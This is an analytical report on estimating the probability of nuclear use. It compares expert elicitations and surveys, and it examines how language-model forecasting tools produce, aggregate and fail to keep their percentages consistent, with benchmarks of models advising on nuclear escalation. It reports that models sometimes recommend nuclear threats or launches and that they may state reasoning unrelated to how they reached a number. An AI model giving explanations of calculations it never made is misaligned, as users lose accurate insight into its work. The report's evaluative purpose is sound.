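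Multiplication explains only part of the disagreement. To reach 9% in five equally likely steps, a participant would have to give each step a probability of about 62%, while the participant at the other extreme would have to give each about 0.006%. Those two people had very different ideas of how a crisis with China would go, and multiplying the steps then magnified the difference.

Skipped steps can change the result even more. If the expert who gave 1% to each step also allows a one-in-a-million chance that the opening crisis leads directly to a nuclear attack on a US state, her total rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 1 million, nearly all of it from the shortcut. For the expert who gave 10% to each step, the same shortcut raises the total by only a tenth. Unlikely shortcuts, which are the hardest to think about, therefore affect the lowest estimates most.

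Workshop participants could leave blank the probabilities of jumps that skipped steps in the escalation, and a blank counted as zero. The Carnegie Endowment researchers made these estimates optional to keep the task manageable, and accept that this may have biased people towards escalation one step at a time. They also doubt that the very smallest numbers mean much, since someone who writes 1 in 10 billion and someone who writes 1 in a million billion presumably both mean that it won't happen. But they think the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion is real, because it can come from the difference between 10% and 1% per step, which skilled forecasters can usually tell apart.

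### Confident about the route, divided on which one

There are sixteen routes from threshold 0 to threshold 5, since a crisis can pass through or skip each of the four thresholds in between. In discussion, participants stressed how hard it was to predict the course of a crisis, but their estimates implied much more confidence. On average, they gave a probability of 0.70 to 0.75 that an all-out war, if it came, would follow the route they considered most likely. If all the routes were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.06.

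The participants disagreed about the most likely route to all-out war. Their answers favoured at least five different routes in every scenario, and as many as eight in some. For one North Korean crisis, one participant was 99.999% sure that an all-out war would come directly from the opening clash, while another was certain that it would pass through every threshold in turn.

Some of this confidence probably comes from the answer sheet. Anyone who filled in only the five required numbers gave the step-by-step route a probability of 100%, perhaps without meaning to. The answer sheet doesn't explain why so many people favoured other routes, which required adding their own jumps.

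Participants also disagreed about what happens after the first nuclear weapon explodes. In about two-thirds of the answers, the war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use and least likely to end in an attack on a US state. The remaining third included every other possible ordering. One participant in the North Korea workshop expected the four crises to develop differently until someone used a nuclear weapon and identically afterwards. Another expected three of the four to look almost the same before first use and the important differences to emerge later.

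The Carnegie Endowment researchers found no relationship between participants' expertise and their estimates, but with only 39 widely scattered sets of answers, they could easily have missed a modest one. A consistent difference between professions would have helped the analyst, because she could then have asked which profession had the better record. The researchers did notice that nuclear experts expected a conflict to move quickly, whereas forecasters expected it to take longer and said that a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates.

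### The London forecast

An earlier dispute shows where such differences come from, because both sides published the steps behind their estimates. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a forecasting group called Samotsvety considered whether people should leave London. Eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill someone living there in the next month. According to the Carnegie Endowment, their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 20 billion, so the highest was about four million times the lowest.

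The group dropped the highest and lowest answers, combined the rest and advised against evacuating. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy scholar at the think tank New America, then went through the forecast step by step and gave his own figures.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| London is hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
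| A well-informed resident fails to get out first | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| A resident still there dies, given a hit | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Overall chance of death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

The two sides' estimates differ by at most a factor of four on any step, but their final answers differ by a factor of fifteen.

Scoblic disputed the forecast's starting point as well as its numbers. Samotsvety started with the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, which has no precedent. He preferred to start with the chance of a conventional war, because the two sides have a long history of coming close to one and pulling back. He put the chance of a conventional war within a year at 5% and the chance of it turning nuclear at 25%, which gives a 1.25% chance of nuclear escalation within a year. He based the 25% on his own judgement and an informal survey of nuclear experts, whose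 answers varied widely.

Scoblic objected mainly to the 18% estimate, which implies an 82% chance that London escapes even after Russia and NATO have used nuclear weapons on each other. Strategists have argued since the early Cold War over whether anyone could contain such a war. Scoblic thought even odds would be reasonable, then gave a higher estimate. He pointed out that Russian doctrine includes strikes on political centres and that people under attack want to hit back. He also cited General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that the command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

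Two of the forecasters replied that much of the gap came from other steps. They had assumed that their readers would leave London at early warning signs, while Scoblic had pictured people trying to flee once nuclear war had begun. He accepted that their assumption made escape more likely. They also challenged his baseline, an earlier estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. That estimate was the simple average of several forecasts, a method that lets the highest ones dominate. They got 0.13% from the same forecasts by using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low forecasts more influence. Scoblic agreed that this would bring his figure down a bit.

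The forecasters concluded that these two points accounted for most of the gap. That is roughly true of the totals, but neither point addresses the step on which the two sides differed most, whether London would be hit. They disagreed about what probability complete ignorance would imply for that step. The forecasters listed four possible outcomes of a first nuclear exchange: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to somewhere like London. They argued that someone with no idea which would happen should give each 25%, so 18% for London was not especially confident. Scoblic answered that they could just as well have split containment into one battlefield, one region or the whole country, and each new category would have lowered the chance of London being hit. Laplace's rule has the same weakness, since its estimates also depend on how the possible outcomes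 are divided.

### One direct question

Asking for a single probability avoids the multiplication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters answered questions about several kinds of catastrophe, including whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 and by 2030. The answer for 2024 was no, which does little to separate good forecasts from bad ones.

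The institute later took part in a larger survey devoted to nuclear risk, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The respondents were 110 experts with several years' experience in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median expert spent about seven and a half hours on the two rounds of questions, and the median superforecaster about thirteen. A shorter version went to 401 members of the public.

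| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' 5% comes to roughly 0.24% a year if spread evenly over about 21 years, and the superforecasters' 1% comes to roughly 0.05% a year. Both are well below Hellman's 1% a year, though his figure is for a different event.

The superforecasters' records give reason to take their lower figure seriously, but Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for such forecasters' skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months. Nobody knows whether that skill extends to forecasts two decades ahead, or to an event with no recent precedent. Earlier surveys don't settle the matter either. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred,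 but a 20% estimate implies an 80% chance of that outcome.

The forecasts could not be checked against events until 2045, so the researchers tried another check, called reciprocal scoring. They asked everyone to predict the median expert's answer, on the theory that people who are good at this also tend to forecast well. Experts in the worst-scoring third gave a median of 25% for nuclear catastrophe, compared with 2% in the best-scoring third and 0.5% in the middle. This may be a reason to discount the highest estimates, but the evidence linking this skill to accuracy is limited and may not extend to long-range questions. Reciprocal scoring would also be a poor test for a language model, because a model with the published survey in its training text could repeat the experts' median perfectly, whatever the real risk.

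The survey also covered the analyst's region. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 19%. Both groups estimated that an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, but a quarter of the experts thought it would make little or no difference and another quarter thought it would multiply the risk by at least 5.5. Those multipliers come from only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters, and Williams and colleagues regret that they had few participants from East Asia.

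### Disagreement about war or trouble with numbers?

The Carnegie Endowment researchers think it would be a mistake to give up on forecasting nuclear use, as they expect readers of their results will want to do. They attribute the uncertainty to "profound disagreements between informed, experienced, and skilled experts" about how escalation works, which the numbers merely make visible.

There is good evidence that some disagreements about escalation reflect different beliefs about the world, such as which routes to war are most likely and whether anyone can stop a nuclear war once it starts. After Scoblic and the Samotsvety forecasters cleared up a misunderstanding and a point of statistics, they still disagreed about whether escalation can be controlled. Wide gaps also appear when people estimate a risk directly instead of multiplying probabilities for successive steps. Williams and colleagues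 asked for the chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, before 2030. The expert median was 1%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold range.

But the researchers go too far when they say that the uncertainty is not an artefact of their method. They report that some workshop participants still struggled with conditional probabilities after practising. The optional jumps and the missing deadline probably widened the gaps too. Long surveys have similar problems. In the survey to 2045, 50 of the 151 experts and superforecasters had at least one answer removed because it contradicted their written reasons or was incoherent. An incoherent answer might, for example, put the risk of catastrophe above the participant's overall estimate both if an event happened and if it didn't. These removals affected fewer than 5% of the forecasts, so most of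 the disagreement must have another source. The Carnegie researchers could learn how much their ladder adds to the disagreement by asking the same people directly for the chance of all-out war and comparing their answers with the product of their steps.

The two studies found more agreement on what would reduce the risk. The median expert in the survey thought that a package of six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders, would halve the risk of catastrophe. The median superforecaster expected a 42% cut, although the two groups' initial estimates of the risk differed by a factor of five. In the workshops, the steps that were most valuable to prevent, according to participants' estimates, tended to be the same ones, mostly near the top of the ladder. This agreement is partly a result of the ladder's structure, since most routes to all-out war pass through those steps.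 Individual answers still varied a good deal.

Experts disagree too widely about absolute probabilities for their answers to be much of a test of AI estimates. If one tool put the chance of a deliberate detonation before 2030 at 0.2% and another at 8%, both would fall within the middle half of the experts' answers. James Acton, a nuclear scholar whom Scoblic quotes, says he believes in probabilistic forecasting but can't estimate the chance of nuclear use even to an order of magnitude.

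## How does a language model arrive at a number, and how stable is it?

The analyst can find out how the tool produced its 3% for the Taiwan standoff and whether it would produce the same figure again, even though neither past events nor expert opinion can show whether 3% is right. If the tool returns 3% on Monday and 12% on Tuesday, with no news in between, she has reason to distrust both figures.

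Few researchers have asked language models directly for the probability of nuclear use. A brief search found one study that did. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave several models news reports from the first days of the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States, and asked them 42 questions about what would happen next. One question, set just after the Natanz nuclear facility was damaged, was "Could nuclear weapons be used as part of the conflict?"

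### From question to percentage

That question doesn't define "use". It also has no deadline, so one model could have answered for the next few days and another for the whole war. Li and colleagues later checked which events had happened by the time of writing, allowing at least a week for each, but their prompt didn't mention that cut-off. The word "could" makes the question even vaguer, because almost anything could happen.

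The next step is to supply documents. For each date, Li and colleagues collected earlier articles from twelve news outlets, put the newest first and cut the text off at about 480,000 characters. They deliberately kept different outlets' accounts of the same event, since a real forecasting system would encounter the same duplication. But ten versions of one alarming report take up ten times as much space as one, and it is hard to know how much this repetition changes the final percentage.

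The model then writes an analysis, and two models can produce different analyses from the same articles. Shortly before the first strikes on Iran, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model gave considerable weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva, so their probabilities that Washington would put sanctions and diplomacy ahead of force were higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a much lower probability, on the grounds that the American build-up had become too large to reverse without losing credibility. Human analysts could have disagreed in the same way.

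Finally, someone has to extract the number. The answers in this study varied so much in form that two researchers read every response and recorded the probabilities by hand. Automated systems avoid this by requiring a fixed format. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.1 that it was a well-calibrated forecaster and required a number from 0 to 1, an explanation, up to five reasons on each side and the main uncertainties. Their instructions list the number first, so if the model follows that order, it commits to a number before writing the explanation. It may have worked through the question beforehand, but the reasons it gives are not necessarily the ones that produced the number.

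### A percentage is generated text

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. As an invented example, suppose the model has written "the chance of nuclear use is" and gives "2%" a probability of 0.30, "3%" a probability of 0.25 and "5%" a probability of 0.20, with the rest spread over other continuations. An analyst who reruns the model from that point many times will see "3%" in about a quarter of the runs. The 0.25 is the probability that the model will write "3%" next, not the probability of nuclear use.

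The calculations inside the model may still reflect something useful about crises. But the model can produce an estimate without looking up comparable standoffs, counting those that ended in nuclear use and dividing by the total. If the analyst asks how the model reached 3%, it will generate more text, which may describe a calculation that never took place.

Some systems do read a number from inside the model. In a later stage of their method, Yuan and colleagues instruct a smaller model to answer only "yes" or "no", and compute the forecast from the probabilities of those two tokens:

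forecast = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

This removes the random draw, since the software uses the probabilities directly. But it measures how strongly the model favours "yes" as the next word. Yuan and colleagues made that quantity useful for forecasting by training the model on questions with known outcomes. For questions about nuclear use in a crisis, every known outcome since 1945 would be "no".

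### Borrowed forecasts

Some of the documents a tool finds may contain forecasts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model can copy human estimates from its training text or from search results. Their example is a question on the prediction site Manifold about whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023. A tool that finds such a page can match the crowd's forecast without any forecasting ability.

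Newspapers repeat the few well-known estimates for nuclear war, so several tools can draw on the same one. If three tools give the analyst 3%, 3% and 4% after finding the same article quoting one expert, she has one expert's opinion rather than three independent estimates. If a press report then quotes the 3% from her summary, a search the next week may return her own figure as if it were new evidence.

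Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites from their forecaster's searches. The searches could still return a news story that quotes market odds or an expert survey, and the block doesn't change what the model learned in training. The analyst can also read the retrieved documents, remove any that contain a forecast and run the question again. If the estimate falls from 3% to 0.5%, most of the original figure probably came from other people's forecasts. If it stays at 3%, the model may still be repeating an estimate from its training text.

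Borrowing an expert's estimate may well give a better number than any the model would produce unaided. Paleka and colleagues point out that human forecasters also look at the crowd's estimate before giving their own. They propose judging a tool by how much it improves on the crowd's estimate. But measuring that improvement requires outcomes, so this test won't work for nuclear use.

### Five runs, three averages

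In an invented example, the analyst asks her tool the same question five times and gets 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The table shows three ways to combine these answers, and its last column gives the results if the highest answer had been 20% instead of 5%.

| Method | Combined estimate | If the 5% had been 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle value) | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 1.4% | 1.8% |
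| Arithmetic mean (the sum divided by five) | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The right choice depends on why the runs differ. If the highest run came from misreading the question, the median is suitable because it doesn't depend on how high that run was. If that run picked up a real danger that the others missed, it should count, and the arithmetic mean gives it the most influence. The geometric mean falls in between, but a single run of 0% would make it zero. The analyst should ask for all five runs, because a summary that reports only "1.9%" doesn't show that four of them gave 2% or less.

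More runs reduce only one kind of error. Suppose every run equals the true probability plus an error that all runs share, b, plus random noise with standard deviation σ that is independent from run to run. The expected squared error of the average of n runs is then:

b² + σ²/n

If the shared error is 3 percentage points and the noise is 2, a single run has an expected squared error of 9 + 4 = 13. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 9.4, and averaging a thousand reduces it to just over 9. If the true chance is 1%, the average converges on 4%. An analyst who sees the averages converge might mistake that for growing accuracy.

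Shared errors can come from anything the runs have in common, such as the wording, the retrieved articles or the gaps in the historical record that the model learned from. Using models from several companies may help a little, but those models probably learned from much of the same public text.

### Tests that need no nuclear outcome

Probabilities have to obey certain rules whatever happens. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using those rules to test forecasting models when nobody knows the right answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) built a benchmark around a longer list of rules. The analyst can apply several of them to the Taiwan standoff right away. The failing answers below are invented.

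| Test | Rule | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | The two must sum to 100% | Nuclear use 3%, no nuclear use 90% |
| A longer period | It cannot be less likely than a shorter one | Within 30 days 3%, within 90 days 2% |
| A joint event | It cannot be more likely than either part | War 10%, war with nuclear use 12% |
| A conditional probability | The joint chance is the first chance times the second given the first | War 10%, nuclear use given war 30%, both 6% |
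| Rewording | The same event must get the same answer | "Use a nuclear weapon" 3%, "carry out a nuclear attack or other detonation" 7% |

If a tool's answers fail a consistency check, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Answers that pass can still be wrong. A tool that gives nuclear use 3% and no nuclear use 97% is consistent, but so is one that gives 30% and 70%.

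The negation test can also miss large inconsistencies when the event is rare. Suppose the tool gives nuclear use a probability of 0.3% and its absence 99%. The sum is 99.3%, so the gap from 100% looks like a rounding error. But the second answer implies a 1% chance of nuclear use, more than three times the first. For small probabilities, the analyst should check the ratio of the two implied risks as well as the sum.

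Yuan and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their search-equipped GPT-5.1 forecaster, using 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. Another model wrote related questions for each one, such as its opposite, and the forecaster answered every question separately. The probabilities for a pair of opposites should sum to 1, but the mean squared gap was 0.047. This is a root-mean-square error of about 22 percentage points, a figure that a few very large misses can raise. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one had to happen, the same measure was 47 points. The forecaster did better on nested events, such as winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%, where the second cannot be more likely than the first. The average violation there was about 2 points per neighbouring pair.

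Splitting a problem among several models creates similar errors. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), three different models each estimated the probability of one of the three possible results of New York's 2026 election for governor. Their estimates were 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133% instead of 100%. For emergency declarations by the World Health Organization, three estimates added up to only 71%. A crisis tool that assigned each step of an escalation ladder to a different model could produce similarly inconsistent estimates.

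Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), however, found in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that most models scored very well on consistency among the possible outcomes of a single event. The results most likely differ because a model can make its numbers add up when it sees all the outcomes together, whereas Yuan and colleagues asked about each one separately. An analyst who asks for all the outcomes at once would therefore get more consistent estimates, but they might not be more accurate.

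Yuan and colleagues tried to repair the inconsistencies, and their results support this caution. Replacing the answers with the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 3%. Prompting a language model to reconcile the answers, without special training, also removed every violation but made accuracy 4% worse. Their best method was to train a model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts, which cut inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9%. Without the reasoning, the gain in accuracy fell below 3%. A vendor can therefore sell a tool whose forecasts are perfectly consistent but no more accurate than those of an inconsistent one.

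When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs in the same experiments, violations of the rules about sums fell by about 42%. If the violations had been pure noise, averaging ten independent runs would have removed about 90% of the squared error. A rough estimate from the formula above is that more than half of the original inconsistency was common to the runs, so averaging could not remove it.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

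Most of the evidence about stability on nuclear questions comes from tests in which researchers ask models what a government should do. The broadest is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. It contains 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, non-proliferation (stopping other countries' nuclear programmes) and proliferation (whether to build nuclear weapons). The researchers varied which country the decision-maker represented and, for escalation, added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

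In one escalation scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run so that a preference for the first or last answer would not distort the totals. They define the nuclear-option rate as the share of responses that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

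| Model | Nuclear-option rate | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Rate when advising the US | Rate when advising North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 47% | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 25% | 42% | 13% | 39% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 49% | 17% | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13% | 72% | 13% | 10% | 33% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 31% | 34% | 13% | 55% |
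| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 47% | 21% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 36% | 20% | 6% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 37% | 27% | 12% | 33% |

Across the eight models, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts. Some differences were minor, such as a conventional threat in four runs and conventional force in the fifth. But on 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11%, the answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. Agreement was higher for arms control (65%) and non-proliferation (63%), and almost complete for proliferation (99%), where nearly every response advised against building nuclear weapons.

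Almost all the nuclear answers were threats. Gemini was the most consistent model and the most likely to advise no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its escalation responses, so stable answers are not always cautious. Claude never recommended nuclear use. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts on which it recommended something non-nuclear in its other runs, so a user who asked once could easily have received the opposite kind of advice.

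Changing the country the models advised changed the average nuclear-option rate, which was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan, 12% for China and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some of the differences may be justified by the countries' different forces and doctrines. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller sample they reviewed by hand, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The study can't show how much of the gap reflects doctrine and how much comes from the way people write about North Korea.

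The added sentences mattered less. One version of each scenario stated that the situation threatened the country's survival and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This version raised DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate from 16% to 24%, and GPT's and GLM's by about four percentage points each. The other five models showed no significant change. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. Jensen and colleagues never tested the survival sentence on its own, so they cannot tell which of the two sentences caused these changes.

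The benchmark measures recommended actions, not the probability of nuclear war, so GLM's 23%, like the 95% from Payne's games, is not an estimate of real-world risk. The scenarios have no correct answers, and Jensen and colleagues did not give them to human experts, who might disagree just as often.

It is also unclear how much of this instability would carry over to percentages. A tiny change can flip a recommendation between two nearly tied options but might move a probability only from 2% to 2.5%. An estimate could also rise from 1% to 8% without changing the recommended action. The 43% figure is a good reason to run the analyst's question many times, but it can't be used to predict how widely the answers will vary.

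### Wording and language

Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study of free-form answers in simulated military crises, in which Shrivastava and colleagues found that models' decisions changed when a prompt was reworded or simply run again. Translation can have a much larger effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used nine models as advisers to Alpha, a fictional country competing with its neighbour Beta for a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, Beta cannot retaliate, and a launch wins the game immediately. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

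In a version where Alpha was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of 30 English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, its rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% to 13% when Alpha was ahead, but it recommended a launch in every run when the sides were level, whatever the language. Japanese had little or no restraining effect on five other models, which recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

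Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using Claude Sonnet and the version in which Alpha was winning.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning accounted for most of the difference. But adding only an instruction to reason in English to the original English prompt raised the launch rate from 40% to 93% (top-left figure). A designer might add such a line without expecting it to change the advice.

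The reasoning text may help explain these results. In the original English runs, Claude recommended a launch in one of the 13 responses that used moral vocabulary, compared with 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent cautions that this is only an association, since the model generates its reasons and its decision together. A Claude model translated the prompts, so subtle differences in wording may explain part of the Japanese effect. They can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, which occurred with the English scenario unchanged.

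The design of the scenario also affects what models choose. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models generally took more risks in geopolitical scenarios when the wording emphasised losses rather than gains. Yet they picked the most escalatory option only once in more than 700 decisions in English, while some models in Touchent's game launched almost every time. In that game, a launch guarantees victory without penalty, so the rules partly explain the high launch rates.

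None of these wording and language experiments tested probability estimates. The analyst could easily fill part of that gap by asking the tool her Taiwan question thirty times in English and thirty times in Chinese, with the same definition of nuclear use and the same 30-day limit. If the English answers centred on 1% and the Chinese answers on 6%, she could average all sixty, but she would have no way to know which language had produced the better estimate.

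## Do good general forecasting scores carry over to nuclear questions?

An analyst who can't tell whether her tool answers better in English or Chinese might look at its forecasting record. Language models have answered thousands of forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, on subjects including elections, share prices and armed conflict, and the best models do well. If that skill is general, it should also help with the Taiwan question.

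### The record on ordinary questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known public test, ForecastBench. It asks about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers, and scores forecasts as the outcomes come in. Some questions come from prediction markets and the rest from regularly updated datasets. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 was the best model with a Brier score of 0.101, behind superforecasters at 0.081. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, also from the institute, later put the gap at 0.017 and projected parity for November 2026. Parity may have come sooner, according to the institute's latest assessment, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026.

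The word "likely" is needed because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasts in 2024. Its first superforecaster sample and the newest models answered none of the same questions, so it has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute says that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with a human baseline that is two years old. Good Judgment owns the Superforecaster trademark and has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute concedes the same point.

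Early results can also reverse. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did by April. At that time, the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions was about 0.039, and the best AI's was 0.059.

On market questions, ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared their scores with what they would have got by copying that price. As of 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecaster median came close but didn't beat it either. A tool can therefore score well on these questions by staying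 near a good price. The analyst has no price for nuclear use over Taiwan with a comparable track record.

Other comparisons also place models close to the experts but leave the ranking in doubt. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes one system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but on questions that had already resolved. The system's developers also ran a live trial on 64 markets, which they said were too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus.

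Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 464 questions from 2024 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.135, and the experts still did significantly better. The models are now old, but two findings bear on the analyst's work. The questions resolved after 38 days on average, close to the 30 days in the Taiwan question, so they at least test forecasting over a similar period. Also, both DeepSeek models, which Lu accessed through the company's own service, gave no answer to nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan. Lu attributes these missing answers, which a good average score would not have revealed, to censorship.

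Even on a sceptical reading of the evidence, an analyst using these tools can probably answer an ordinary political question in minutes, and nearly as well as a superforecaster. Matching superforecasters is less reassuring on nuclear questions, because nobody has been able to test superforecasters on those either.

### What a Brier score can detect at 1%

A forecast of 1% for nuclear use is ten times as high as one of 0.1%, but if no nuclear weapon is used, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001, which an ordinary leaderboard would lose to rounding. The Forecasting Research Institute once expected models to take a year to close a gap with superforecasters of 0.017, which is about 170 times as large.

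Knowing the true probability doesn't change this much. If the true chance is q and the tool says p, its expected Brier score is worse than that of a perfect forecaster by

(p − q)²

The squared difference between the forecast and the true chance is 0.000081 when the true chance is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%. It is 0.01, more than a hundred times as much, when the true chance is 60% and the forecast is 50%. Developers who want a better Brier score therefore have more to gain from working on questions with chances near 50%. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the other questions scores 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but does somewhat better on the 50% questions gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10.

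A likelihood ratio is more sensitive to small probabilities. It compares how probable the observed outcomes would be under each forecast. After n independent cases without the event, the ratio in favour of 0.1% over 1% is

(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ

It takes about 330 cases without a nuclear detonation to favour a probability of 0.1% per case over 1% by 20 to 1. Favouring 0.01% over 0.1% by the same margin takes about 3,300. The three India–Pakistan crises favour 0.3% per crisis over 3% by less than 1.1 to 1. A single detonation would be much more informative, favouring 1% over 0.1% by 10 to 1.

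Researchers could still test how well a tool forecasts rare events in general. There are thousands of opportunities each year for coups, bank failures and large earthquakes, so researchers could collect a few thousand forecasts of around 1% and check whether about one in a hundred came true. This would be well worth doing, because a tool whose "1%" events happened 5% of the time would not deserve trust on nuclear use.

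Passing would be weaker evidence, because many of those events have usable base rates. A tool could do well by finding them, but that step fails for nuclear use. Errors in recorded outcomes also matter more as probabilities shrink. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when software looks up how questions turned out. If the software wrongly records just 1% of non-events as events, something with a true chance of 0.1% will appear to happen 1.1% of the time, and a tool that estimated 1% will look very accurate even though its estimate was ten times too high.

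### Low forecasts on KalshiBench

One test reports separately how the low forecasts turned out. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, 300 yes-or-no questions from the American prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. He gave five models each question and its resolution rules, told them to be calibrated, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 that the outcome would be "yes".

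His main measure is expected calibration error, which groups forecasts into bands, such as 0% to 10%, and compares the average forecast in each band with the share of events that happened. The error is the average of these gaps, with more weight on bands that contain more forecasts. The results ranged from 0.120 to 0.395, or 12 to 39.5 percentage points. Events happened in 40% of the questions, so forecasting 40% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.24, which only Claude Opus 4.5 beat.

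| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | "No" answers | Forecasts below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.433 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |

Nel concludes that the models are badly overconfident. The last two columns, which come from his appendix and his results by band, suggest a second problem. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50% only once. The most likely explanation is that it was stating its confidence in its answer, so "no, 95" meant a 5% chance of the event, while the scoring treated it as 95%. If the event didn't happen, GPT-5.2 received a squared error of 0.90 instead of 0.0025. Claude's two columns nearly match, and it has by far the best score. Much of the difference between the models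 may therefore come from how they interpreted one line of the instructions.

Some overconfidence remains after this correction. When the models' stated confidence was above 90%, 15% to 32% of their yes-or-no answers were wrong, depending on the model.

The lowest forecasts matter most to the analyst. Claude gave 36 events a chance below 10%, averaging 5.4%. Seven of them (19%) happened, more than three times the forecast rate, and a miss that large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. Qwen's 73 lowest forecasts averaged 3.9%, but 36% of those events happened, about the same as the rate for all questions.

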